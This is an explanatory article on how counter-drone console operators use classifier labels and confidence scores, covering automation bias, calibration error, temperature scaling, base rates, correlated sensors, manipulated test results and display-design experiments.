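# Operator trust, automation bias and classifier confidence in counter-drone consoles

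## What the operator decides and what the console supplies

A counter-drone system is a set of sensors, software and weapons for finding small uncrewed aircraft and, where the law allows, stopping them. The sensors are usually a mix of radar, radio receivers, cameras and microphones. Methods of stopping a drone include jamming its radio link, taking over its controls, and hitting it with an interceptor or a laser. The operator works at a console, a screen with a map that shows the objects the sensors have picked up, and decides what to do about each one.

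Software does much of the sorting before the operator looks. It joins successive detections into a track, a running record of one airborne object's position, speed and history. A classifier, a program trained on examples to tell kinds of object apart, then attaches a label such as "bird" or "quadcopter". It often adds a confidence score, which is a probability only if someone has checked it against outcomes. A cue is any automated output that points the operator towards a judgment, such as a label, alert, score or recommendation. Operators sometimes follow false cues and reject true ones. Air-defence crews had this problem long before small drones became common. In 2003, US Army Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft.

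Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401) coordinates US counter-drone work across the military and with civilian agencies. According to Soldier Systems' *JIATF-401 Leads a New Era in Counter-SUAS Defense* (2026), the Pentagon set it up in August 2025. It replaced an earlier joint office. In November 2026, Brigadier General Matt Ross was still its director and it reported to the deputy secretary of war, according to ExecutiveGov's *BG Matt Ross*.

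### FAAD C2, a console in use

The US Army's Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control (FAAD C2) software merges reports from many sensors into one picture of the airspace and directs weapons from it. Northrop Grumman supplies it, and units use it against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds as well as drones. Oo, Dove and colleagues at the US Military Academy at West Point took the operators' basic course and proposed changes to the screen in *Securing the Skies* (2025). Their account gives a fair idea of what an operator sees.

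An aircraft that enters the monitored airspace first appears in yellow, the colour for "unknown", which means that the operator has not yet assessed the track or given it a more specific label, such as suspect or hostile. To learn more, the operator reads the track's details in a pop-up box that users call the hook bubble (to "hook" a track is to select it).

The Army's acquisition office credits FAAD C2 with more than 400 intercepts of rockets, shells and mortar rounds and no friendly-fire incidents, a record that Oo and colleagues cite. That record is weak evidence about drones, because a small drone is much harder to identify and predict than a mortar round on its way into a base.

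FAAD C2 is also due to be replaced. In October 2025 the defence company Anduril won an Army competition for new counter-drone fire-control software, and Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril for counter-drone fire control system* (2025) quoted the responsible colonel as saying the winner would replace FAAD C2. JIATF-401 then chose Anduril's Lattice software as its common command-and-control system in March 2026, under an $87 million order, according to the official release in PJ Media's *America Steps Up Drone Defense With New Tracking System* (2026). The change will probably be gradual, because FAAD C2 holds safety approvals and certified data links that its successor has to match, as Defense-Aerospace's *Anduril Wins Army Counter-UAS Fire-Control Competition* notes. With either system, someone still has to decide what to do about an unknown track.

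### One track, from detection to decision

Suppose a radar at an air base picks up a small object a mile from the fence, flying at 200 feet and 45 miles an hour. At that height and speed, it could be a small commercial drone or a goose. If it holds its course, it will reach the fence in 80 seconds, and the operator has several questions to settle in that time.

The console supplies most of the answer to whether something is there, since a track exists only if sensors have reported something more than once. But *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere, 2026) reviewed trials of systems from several makers and found that rain, terrain and radio interference increase false alarms and make real tracks drop out. Sensors also differ in how much information they provide. Passive radar, which listens for disturbances in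 radio signals already in the air, gives only a rough position, but that is enough to tell an operator that something needs attention.

Identifying what the object is is the classifier's proper job. The software compares the track's speed, radar return or camera image with what it learned in training and picks the best match from a fixed list. Small drones can look like birds or aircraft to the sensors, so the operator will usually want a second source, typically a camera turned onto the track. With a good picture, the operator may soon be sure that the object is a quadcopter.

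**Whose is it?** Identification is the judgment that a track is friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown. Correctly classifying a drone as a quadcopter does little to settle this, because the base's own security team, a wedding photographer and an attacker may all fly the same model. With crewed military aircraft the operator can use IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. Small drones seldom carry such a transponder, but the console can draw on flight authorisations, on the identity signals that some drones broadcast, or on a radio receiver that recognises the control link. Doroftei and colleagues note that radio identification can fail when a drone flies autonomously or hops between frequencies. A drone with no detectable signal may be an attacker or a friendly drone with a faulty transmitter.

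**What is the drone's intent?** The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a military study centre that works with NATO, counts something as a threat only if there is both the intent and the means to do harm. The console shows the drone's course and speed, and a camera may show something slung underneath. But course and speed are only proxies for intent, since a hobbyist who wants to photograph the runway also flies towards it.

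JIATF-401's July 2026 handbook, as summarised in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems*, divides a drone threat into the person flying it, the platform, the process by which that person controls it, and the payload. A classifier's label covers only the platform. Other sensors may help with the control link and the payload, but the pilot often remains unknown until somebody finds them, and sometimes nobody does in time. In December 2023 unidentified drones appeared on and off for 17 days over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia, and the Air Force moved its F-22 fighters away before officials could work out what was flying, who was flying it or why.

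**May it be engaged?** The answer depends on law, on the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when force is allowed) and on what else is in the air, because jamming can disturb the radar, communications and satellite navigation of passing airliners. Much of this is settled before any track appears. According to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026), five US departments signed an agreement in November 2026 under which the Federal Aviation Administration reviews the safety of proposed counter-drone systems and may restrict airspace if it sees a remaining risk. The departments did not release the text. A console can show the rules in force at a site, but a classifier's output cannot give permission to engage.

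The person at the screen often does not decide whether to jam or shoot down a drone. Most European Union states let authorised bodies detect drones but reserve jamming or shooting for the military or specialised police, so a civilian operator at an airport assesses the track and passes it on. On American bases, the rules were for a time unclear even to those in charge. Ross told CTC Sentinel (2026), a West Point journal on terrorism, that one of his task force's first jobs was to clarify the guidance to installation commanders, to help the person in the operations centre "who has to identify an incursion" and decide what to do about it.

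### What a label can hide

Consoles do not always separate classification from identification. "Bird" and "quadcopter" are classifications, while "friendly" and "hostile" are identifications, and "suspect" marks a track that looks potentially hostile. A console can show all of these labels in the same place on the screen and in the same typeface.

"Unknown" is the most ambiguous label. On FAAD C2 it means that the operator has not assessed the track yet. As a classifier's output it may mean that no class on the list matched well. As an identification it may mean that a person has examined the object closely and still cannot tell whose it is. An operator who takes over a shift and finds a yellow track needs to know which meaning applies, because an unassessed track still has to be examined, whereas after a close examination the operator has to decide what to do without knowing whose the object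 is.

An automatic "hostile" label raises a different difficulty because no sensor measures hostility. The software applies a rule that someone wrote, for example that a quadcopter inside a certain radius, heading inwards and giving no identity signal, counts as hostile. An operator who accepts the label also accepts the assumptions about ownership and intent built into that rule. Suppose that the label "quadcopter" is right 95 times in 100, and that one quadcopter in ten near this base belongs to someone who means harm. Then about ten in every hundred tracks labelled "quadcopter" are hostile. A perfect classifier would barely change that figure, but better information about who flies near the base would.

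### Who has to act: semi-automatic and automatic modes

In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the operator consents. For example, the console might recommend an interceptor against an incoming quadcopter, but the interceptor doesn't launch until the operator presses a key. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it, so the same interceptor would launch at the end of a countdown if the operator did nothing. Patriot has both modes.

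In 2021 Pentagon policy still required a person to take part in the decision, according to the counter-drone official Colonel Marc Pelini in ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021), though the same report raised the possibility that swarms might one day require faster decisions than a person can make. In the 2026 handbook, AI still sorts and flags while people choose the targets, but more autonomy is expected to be allowed in combat than over American towns. In an October 2026 announcement carried by Soldier Systems, the Israeli company Skapion described a counter-swarm system that can run fully autonomously or under a single operator's supervision, as the customer prefers.

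### Words for what operators do with cues

Trust is an operator's attitude towards the system, and an operator's actions do not always match it. An operator who thinks the classifier is poor at dusk has low trust in it at dusk, but may still follow its label when there are 80 seconds left and no working camera.

Compliance and reliance describe how an operator responds to the console. Compliance is acting when the system gives a cue, such as turning a camera onto a track when an alert sounds. Reliance is holding back when the system gives no cue, such as catching up on the log because no alert has sounded. An operator can be high on one and low on the other. Frequent false alarms, such as an alert for every gull, give operators reason to comply less, while a missed drone gives them reason to rely on the console less and go back to watching the raw picture.

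Automation bias is the habit of putting an automated cue in place of one's own checking, so that the system's errors become the operator's errors. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe severe cases in which people side with the system against contradictory evidence. They divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds:

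- A commission error is acting on a cue that is wrong. An operator jams a police drone because the console labelled it hostile.
- An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no cue. A drone crosses the fence in plain view of a camera, and the operator, who has heard no alert, does not look.

If the console labels a real drone "bird" and the operator dismisses the track, the operator has made a commission error by following a wrong cue. It is easy to mistake for an omission error because the operator takes no action against the drone.

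Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which an operator rejects automated advice that is correct. After a week of false alarms, for example, an operator may dismiss the alert for a real drone. Kahn and colleagues also discuss a case in which bias against the automation caused the harm, so simply training operators to doubt the machine does not solve the problem. Doubt can also delay operators who reach the right decision. Doroftei and colleagues list distrust of automation among the causes of slow decisions, and they put the time available in many high-risk situations at a few tens of seconds.

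The table below sorts the possible outcomes after the console gives a cue, so it excludes omission errors, where the console gave none. It does not record the operator's reasons. An operator who rejected a correct alert because the camera showed an empty sky may have judged sensibly, and one such case does not prove aversion to automation. The operator chooses only the column, by following or rejecting the cue. The row depends on whether the cue was correct, which becomes known later or never. The control mode determines which column results from doing nothing. An operator who does nothing after a recommendation to fire has rejected it in semi-automatic mode and followed it in automatic mode.

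| | Operator follows the cue | Operator rejects the cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Cue is right** | **Correct acceptance.** The label reads "hostile", the drone is hostile, and the operator acts on it. | **Algorithm aversion.** The label reads "hostile", the drone is hostile, and the operator dismisses it as another false alarm. |
| **Cue is wrong** | **Commission error.** The label reads "hostile", the drone belongs to the police, and the operator jams it. | **Correct rejection.** The label reads "hostile", the operator checks with the police, and leaves their drone alone. |

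## Checking what a confidence score means

An operator usually can't tell whether a cue was correct until it is too late to act. A confidence score is an estimate made before then. "Quadcopter, 0.90" seems to mean that nine in ten such labels are correct. Whether that is true depends on how the manufacturer built and tested the classifier, and on what flies near the site where the console is now used.

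### Where the number comes from

Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn by adjusting a very large number of internal settings. For each track the network computes a raw number, or logit, for every class on its list. A function called softmax then turns the logits into scores. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

$$\text{score}_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

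Here $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$. Suppose a track has logits of 4 for quadcopter, 2 for bird and 0 for aircraft. Raising e to each logit gives 54.6, 7.4 and 1.0, which add up to 63.0. Dividing each by that total gives scores of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the console shows "quadcopter, 0.87".

Softmax turns any set of logits into scores that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The scores therefore look like probabilities, but the formula does not compare them with what the objects turned out to be. In an example from *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), an image classifier's scores were too close to 0 and 1 and had to be moved towards the middle to match the outcomes. According to *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026), a low calibration error justifies reading a score as a probability, but the use of softmax does not.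 This rule holds well beyond astronomy.

Training also tends to push scores too high. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, traced this to the quantity that training minimises, which falls whenever the network gives the correct class a higher score. Once the network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce that quantity by becoming more confident about them. On a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, one network's error rate fell from 29% to 27% during the stage of training in which its probabilities got worse. A newer, more accurate classifier may therefore give less trustworthy scores than the one it replaces.

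A classifier with a fixed list of classes also scores objects that belong to none of them. If a balloon drifts over the base and the list has only quadcopter, bird and aircraft, the three softmax scores still add up to 1, and one of them has to come top. According to *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026), classifiers that recognise drones by their radio signals reach high accuracy but typically assume that every drone type appeared in training.

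### Testing the score against outcomes

To test a score, someone has to collect tracks whose true class they know and compare the scores with the results. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$, labels with score $p$ are right with probability $p$:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

No finite test can check every possible confidence score separately, so testers sort the classifier's labels into bins by score. For each bin, they compare the average score with the share of labels that were right. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average score. With perfect calibration the points lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence.

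The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between score and accuracy, with each bin weighted by the number of labels in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

There are $M$ bins and $n$ labels in all. $|B_m|$ is the number of labels in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that were right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average score. Take an invented test of 200 labels:

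| Scores in the bin | Labels | Average score | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.95 | 80 of 100 (0.80) | 0.15 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 60 | 0.75 | 45 of 60 (0.75) | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 40 | 0.55 | 24 of 40 (0.60) | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.085. This is within the usual range, as Guo and colleagues found errors of about 4% to 10% for most of the image and text classifiers they tested. But an operator is most likely to act on labels in the top bin, where labels scored 0.95 are right only 80% of the time. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin and here is 0.15.

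The ECE also ignores the direction of the error. *V-ECE* (2026) splits it into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, which are 0.075 and 0.01 in this example. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, showed that the ECE can stay small however large the risk from overconfidence is, because a gap between score and accuracy counts the same at every score. If labels scored 0.99 are right 94% of the time, the operator meets six times as many errors as the score implies. At a score of 0.60, the same gap of 0.05 means 45 errors per hundred labels instead of 40.

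Pooled results can hide poor calibration at a single site. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) tested programs that recognise birds by their calls. The ECE of one program, Perch v2, ranged from 1.37 percentage points on one dataset to 22.46 on another, and every program had a lower ECE on the pooled data than its average across the datasets. A maker that pools trials from several airfields could likewise report a good ECE while the score is badly off at one of them.

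### Correcting the score with temperature scaling

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before softmax. Testers choose the $T$ that best fits the scores to labelled examples kept out of training. A $T$ above 1 lowers the top score, and a $T$ below 1 raises it. With $T = 2$, the logits 4, 2 and 0 from the earlier example become 2, 1 and 0, and the score for quadcopter drops from 0.87 to 0.67. The label stays the same because dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest. In the largest drop Guo and colleagues reported, the ECE of a 110-layer network fell from 16.53% to 1.26%.

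Recent results from sensors more like those used with a counter-drone console are mixed. In *MUSE* (2026), a classifier for millimetre-wave radio sensing was overconfident on all four of its datasets, and temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by 45% to 70%. On one gesture dataset, the ECE fell from 0.023 to 0.007.

In *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection*, Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tried temperature scaling on three public drone benchmarks. It worked on TRIDENT, a set of short clips with picture, sound and radio signal, where the task is to decide whether a drone is present. For a system that combined the three sensors' scores, it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.154 to 0.057. The test had only 33 independent clips, and the researchers added the noise artificially.

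The correction slightly worsened calibration on MM-UAV, which pairs colour and infrared video. The detector there was already well calibrated, and its ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.058. Tracking also got worse, because the tracking software ignored detections that scored below 0.3 and the correction changed which detections passed that threshold. Recalibrating a console's scores therefore means resetting every threshold that depends on them.

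On the third benchmark, of thermal video, the ECE fell from 0.866 to 0.394, apparently the largest improvement of the three, but the rescaled scores would have been useless to an operator. The fitting procedure had reached its limit of $T = 200$, at which every score is about 0.5. The ECE still improved because most of the measured error came from frames in which the detector had missed the drone.

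Good calibration does not guarantee a useful score either. At a site where 2% of tracks are drones, a program that gave every track a 2% chance of being a drone would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help an operator tell drones from other tracks. Golovchits and colleagues also measured how well low scores picked out wrong labels, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The TRIDENT system, whose calibration had improved so much with temperature scaling, scored 0.496 both before and after scaling. That figure is uncertain because the errors came from a handful of clips, but a buyer should ask for this measure as well as the ECE.

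### Objects and conditions missing from the test

Guo and colleagues state that temperature scaling assumes the examples used for training, correction and testing all come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of objects and conditions. A maker who fits $T$ in June, on quadcopters against a clear sky, has corrected the score only for that mix.

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) reviews detectors used outside their training conditions and finds that their confidence scores can become too high or too low, by amounts that vary with the class and size of the object. A single $T$ cannot correct errors that differ between classes. To fit a new $T$, the maker needs labelled examples from the new conditions, which are hard to get at a site where few drones appear and nobody confirms what most tracks were.

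*DrIFT* (Dadboud, Azad and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of drone images for studying such changes one at a time. The images vary in camera viewpoint, season, weather and background, so a detector trained on drones against the sky can be tested on drones against trees or the ground. The paper's measure of calibration error groups detections by position in the image as well as by score, because a detector may be well calibrated in one part of the image and badly calibrated in another. All the bad-weather images are simulated, because the researchers could not fly drones in such weather. Manufacturers face the same obstacle, so their test data probably also includes little fog or heavy rain.

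Radar has the same weakness. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) deals with radar detectors whose surroundings change after installation. When the echoes differ from those in training, the detectors tend to become overconfident and may give high scores to the wrong class. An installer without labelled tracks might estimate accuracy from the scores alone. One method uses the average score as the estimate. Another uses test data to find a threshold where the share of scores below it equals the error rate, then takes the share below that threshold at the new site as the error rate there. Both methods fail if the relationship between score and error has changed, which is what the installer wanted to find out.

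A partial remedy is to measure how much each new input differs from the training data and lower the confidence score accordingly. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) reports that this gave an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.116 under changed conditions such as darkness and blur, compared with 0.184 for the best existing method. An error of 0.116 is still large for an operator deciding whether to jam a drone.

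### What the score means where drones are rare

Suppose a site records 1,000 tracks a day, of which 20 are drones. The other 980 are birds, aircraft, balloons and clutter. The classifier catches 95% of drones and wrongly labels 5% of the other objects "drone":

| | Labelled "drone" | Labelled something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drones** | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| **Other objects** | 49 | 931 | 980 |
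| **Total** | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Of the 68 "drone" labels, 19 (28%) are right. Most of the alarms the operator sees are therefore false, although the classifier labels 95% of all tracks correctly. Overall accuracy is not very informative here, since a program that never labelled anything "drone" would be right on 98% of tracks.

A better detection rate would hardly raise the share of "drone" labels that are correct. If the classifier caught all 20 drones, 20 of 69 labels (29%) would be right. Cutting false labels from 5% to 1% of other objects would leave about 10 false labels and raise the share to 66%.

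The same effect changes the meaning of a confidence score. Suppose the maker calibrated the score carefully on a test set in which half the objects were drones. On that set, labels scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten, so their odds of being right are 9 to 1. Because drones and other objects were equally common there, a score of 0.9 must have turned up nine times as often for a drone as for something else. That ratio is the evidence in the score, and it can move to another site if drones and other objects look the same there. The starting odds cannot, and the correction replaces them:

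$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{site}}/(1-\pi_{\text{site}})}{\pi_{\text{test}}/(1-\pi_{\text{test}})}$$

Here $s$ is the score, $p$ the probability at the site, and $\pi$ the base rate of drones at the site or in the test set. If the base rate is 2% at the site and 50% in the test set, a score of 0.9 gives odds of 9 × (20/980) ÷ 1 = 0.184, which is a probability of 0.184/1.184, or about 15.5%.

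The formula needs an estimate of the base rate. If drones are 1% of tracks, a score of 0.9 means about an 8% chance that the track is a drone, and if they are 4%, it means about 27%. The base rate also changes with the season and the security situation. During an attack, when half the tracks may be drones, the same score would mean a 90% chance. A console that shows a corrected score should therefore make the assumed base rate easy to find and change.

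Differences in base rates have led to poor calibration in practice. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) reports that the scores from a fault detector for a space launcher's engine electronics were well calibrated on one test set and badly calibrated on another. The paper attributes this to the share of failures in the second set, which differed from the share in the calibration data.

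### Probably a drone and probably hostile

A "drone" score covers only whether a track is a drone, so judging whether it is hostile takes a further estimate. If one in four drones near this site is hostile, a track with a 15.5% chance of being a drone has a 15.5% × 0.25 = 3.9% chance of being a hostile drone, provided hostile drones score about the same as others. The table applies both steps to several scores, all calibrated on a test set that was half drones.

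| Score on the console | Chance that the track is a drone | Chance that it is a hostile drone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.90 | 15.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.99 | 66.9% | 16.7% |
| 0.999 | 95.3% | 23.8% |

Even a perfect score would leave the last column at 25%, and evidence about the pilot or the payload may help little until the operator knows that the track is a drone. Suppose 95% of hostile drones and 20% of other drones broadcast no identity signal. Birds broadcast nothing either, so for a track scored 0.9, a missing signal raises the chance of a hostile drone only from 3.9% to 4.1%. If a camera has already shown that the object is a drone, the missing signal raises the chance from 25% to 61%.

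Whether 4% or 61% is high enough to act on depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, which is a matter for the site's rules.

### Two sensors that fail together

Operators often look for a second source before they believe a label, and consoles often combine several sensors into one score. A second sensor adds less when it makes the same mistakes as the first.

A hypothetical camera classifier labels 90% of drones and 10% of other objects "drone". At the example site, it produces 18 correct "drone" labels and 98 false ones, so a "drone" label is right 15.5% of the time. A second example adds an infrared classifier with the same error rates and counts only the tracks that both classifiers label "drone".

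- If their mistakes are independent, the infrared classifier repeats one in ten of the camera's 98 false labels. That leaves about 10 false labels against 16 drones, and the chance that the track is a drone rises to 62%.
- If half the objects that mislead the camera also mislead the infrared classifier, 49 false labels remain and the chance is 25%.
- If both always make the same mistakes, perhaps because a gliding gull has the same outline in both pictures, the second classifier adds nothing and the chance stays at 15.5%.

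A console that assumes independence would show 62% in all three cases. The combined score would be wrong even if each classifier were perfectly calibrated on its own.

Golovchits and colleagues tested Dempster-Shafer fusion, which assumes that sensors provide independent evidence. For each sensor, the method assigns some belief to each class and reserves the rest as uncertainty. When two sensors agree, it multiplies their uncertainties, so two sensors that are each 0.3 uncertain have a combined uncertainty of 0.09. The researchers considered independence roughly true for picture, sound and radio signal, but doubtful for colour and infrared cameras that film the same scene.

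On TRIDENT, the method classified 97.5% of segments correctly and plain averaging 97.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Under ordinary noise, the method was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.091 against 0.254 for averaging. When the researchers degraded every sensor at once, the method labelled almost every segment "drone" and its ECE rose to 0.328, against 0.148 for averaging. Bad weather and heavy interference can also degrade several sensors at once at a real site, which is when the operator most needs an accurate score.

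The same caution applies to repeated looks by one sensor. The benchmark cuts each of TRIDENT's ten-second clips into 40 segments, but the errors were concentrated in a few clips, so 40 agreeing segments were much weaker evidence than 40 independent observations. An operator who checks a camera classifier's label against the same camera's picture may also be misled by the same glare or distant silhouette. A radio receiver that picks up the drone's control link would be a better second source, because gulls do not emit radio signals.

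### Probability hacking and flattering test results

All these corrections depend on the maker's test results, so those results have to be sound. Janssens and Middeldorp (2026), in *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, use "probability hacking" to mean adjusting how a machine-learning system's performance is measured until the system shows an accuracy that nobody should trust. The term comes from "p-hacking" in statistics, which means trying one analysis after another until a result looks significant. They illustrate probability hacking with two invented cases.

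In the first case, a start-up wins a civil security tender because its radar software scored best in both urban and rural tests. The start-up trained and tested the software only on fixed-wing drones and did not mention this. Attackers then send a rotary-wing drone to a large public event, and the system misses it. Janssens and Middeldorp call this implicit hacking, since nobody meant to deceive. That stretches the term, because the start-up did not tune anything to get a better score. The buyer is still misled.

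In the second case, an army asks for a radar system that detects small drones with at least 85% accuracy. The manufacturer trains its software only on data from clear, dry weather, and an employee manipulates the accuracy figure until it meets the requirement. After the purchase, the army asks how the system was developed, but the manufacturer refuses to say, citing trade secrets. In a hailstorm, the system triggers too early and the commander acts on it, leaving no time to reload before the real attack destroys the base.

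Janssens and Middeldorp propose that whoever puts such a system on the market should register the research design in advance, including later updates. The maker should also disclose the algorithms and data, and explain why it chose the data, what errors they may contain and how it prepared them. Governments should write these conditions into development and purchasing contracts, because hacking is very hard to discover afterwards and a commander cannot check for it. Otherwise a commander might take the blame for a fault that somebody introduced years earlier.

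The proposal puts the duty in the right place, but registration alone would not stop an employee from falsifying results. The buyer would also need to test the system on data the maker has never seen. Janssens and Middeldorp write that a commander must be able to trust the system's output "blindly", but their remedy does not support that much trust. Even an accurate, registered test result describes only the conditions of the test, which will not match a site with different weather, different birds or fewer drones.

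Test results can also be badly wrong without any manipulation. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (Shulman, 2026) examines DroneRF, a public set of radio recordings that researchers use to test drone classifiers. It contains four independent recordings of each of two drone models, one of a third model, and one of the background without drones. Researchers commonly cut recordings like these into many short segments and split them randomly between training and testing. Pieces of the same recording then end up in both sets, so the classifier can succeed by recognising the recording, with its particular background noise, rather than the drone.

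Shulman compared the two ways of testing on the task of telling apart the two drone models with four recordings each. The classifier scored 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 when segments were divided at random, but 0.46, about what guessing would give, when whole recordings were held out of training. In a simulation where the best achievable accuracy was 65%, random splitting gave accuracies of up to 100%. On the simpler task of detecting whether any drone is present, the two tests gave nearly the same score, but Shulman had only one background recording and so could not test this without leakage.

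A confidence score calibrated on leaked segments would have the same fault, and its reliability diagram could still look excellent. A buyer can guard against this by asking how many separate flights, days and places the diagram is based on, and whether any of those flights were also used for training.

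## Showing labels and confidence on the screen

Even if the maker has tested the classifier honestly and the site has corrected its scores for the local base rate, the operator sees only what the designer puts on the screen. The same track can appear as a red symbol, as "drone 90%", or as a grey symbol with a note of which sensors have detected it, and an operator may respond differently to each.

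Showing an automated aid's confidence case by case owes much to an experiment on aircraft icing. McGuirl and Sarter pointed out in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006) that operators often know only a system's overall reliability, which gives them little help in deciding whether to follow its advice in a particular case. They had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an automated aid. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw its confidence change as they flew. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response to icing when that response was not working.

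Like console operators, these pilots received advice that could be wrong and had little time to check it. But a pilot who responds wrongly to ice soon notices that the aircraft is still in trouble, whereas an operator who dismisses a track may never learn what it was. Later experiments gave weaker support for confidence displays, and they too used tasks other than counter-drone work.

Doroftei and colleagues give the fullest account of the consoles themselves, drawing on trials in the European project COURAGEOUS. To protect the makers' anonymity, they describe general patterns and name no system. They report observations without effect sizes. For example, they write that letting operators turn a camera onto a track with a single action had "clear, measurable impact", but they give no measurements or number of operators. Their recommendations are informed advice, and nobody can yet rank them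 by how much each one helps.

### Choosing what to show

The simplest display is a label with no number. An operator can take in "drone" at a glance and has no percentage to misread. But a label scored 0.51 looks the same as one scored 0.99, so the operator cannot tell which of two "drone" tracks to check first.

Ranked alternatives solve part of this problem. "Drone 0.48, bird 0.45" shows a near tie that the label "drone" alone would hide. But if the object is a balloon, or anything else missing from the classifier's list, the ranking can look thorough even though every answer in it is wrong.

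Ingram's (2023) University of Glasgow thesis, *Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems*, compared both of these displays with two others. Seventy-four people judged an image classifier's labels for 160 everyday pictures and either kept each label or wrote their own. Half the labels were wrong, and Ingram cropped and blurred half the pictures. One display showed the label alone. Another added the confidence score as a percentage, a third coloured the label red, yellow or green according to the score, and the last showed a bar graph of the five most probable labels.

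Average trust ranged from 44.7 out of 100 with the label alone to 47.5 with the percentage, a difference that could be due to chance. Higher trust would not have been an improvement, since half the labels were wrong. Ingram found no sign that any of the displays led people to keep more of the right labels and fewer of the wrong ones, as a useful display would. When the picture was blurred and the label was wrong, people kept the label 31% of the time.

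Half the participants liked the bar graph best, and only 7% preferred the label alone. But the bar graph was the slowest display, at 19.2 seconds per picture compared with 16.4 for the label alone. A buyer who chooses a console based on operators' preferences could therefore end up with a slower one that doesn't improve operators' decisions.

The task resembles that of an operator looking at a blurred camera picture with a label underneath. But Ingram's participants had no deadline and faced no consequences for mistakes, and they could usually recognise the object in a clear picture without help. The classifier was also wrong half the time, which no buyer would accept, so the result may not hold for a better one.

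### Which probability to show

If the console does show a number, the designer must decide which probability it represents. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested three options at the University of Michigan. Sixty students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the centre of the screen while an automated detector searched photographs from simulated drones for a person, who counted as the threat. The students could see either the circle or the photographs, so they lost points on the circle each time they looked at the photographs.

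In its less reliable version, the detector caught 13 of 15 threats and gave 11 false alarms in the 35 trials without a threat. One could describe this detector in three ways, and each group of students received one of them:

- It responds correctly to 87% of threats and to 69% of scenes without one (the hit and correct-rejection rates).
- When it gives an alert, it is right 54% of the time, and when it is silent, it is right 92% of the time (the predictive values).
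- It is right 74% of the time overall.

The table gives the results for this version and for a more reliable one. Reliance is the share of silences after which a student neither reported a threat nor looked at the photographs. The score is the average per trial for both tasks combined, out of 15.

| Figures the students saw | Reliance, less reliable detector | Reliance, more reliable detector | Score, less reliable detector | Score, more reliable detector |
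|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 10.97 | 12.22 |
| Overall success rate | 47% | 80% | 10.58 | 12.15 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 38% | 60% | 9.93 | 11.38 |

The students who saw hit and correct-rejection rates did worst because the chance that a given alert or silence is right cannot be worked out from those rates without the base rate, which nobody gave them. The groups did not differ significantly in trust, accuracy of threat detection, or readiness to report a threat without looking. The better figures helped students with the circle task, since those who knew that silences were usually right checked fewer of them.

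Du and colleagues treat it as ideal to leave 92% of silences unchecked when 92% are correct, which is doubtful. If all silences look alike, the case for checking is equally strong each time and depends on how much harm a missed threat would do. At a site where a missed drone could kill someone, the students who checked more often might have had the better policy.

The experiment is closer to console work than most, because the students divided their attention between alerts and another task. It differs from console work in that a threat was present in 30% of trials and the students learned after every trial whether they had been right. The choice of which figure to display matters more where threats are rarer. The classifier at the example site catches 95% of drones, but only 28% of its "drone" labels are right. Doroftei and colleagues recommend a live display of the estimated detection probability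 and false-alarm rate. The Michigan result is a reason not to show the detection probability alone, since an operator may take "detects 95%" to mean there is a 95% chance that this alert is a drone.

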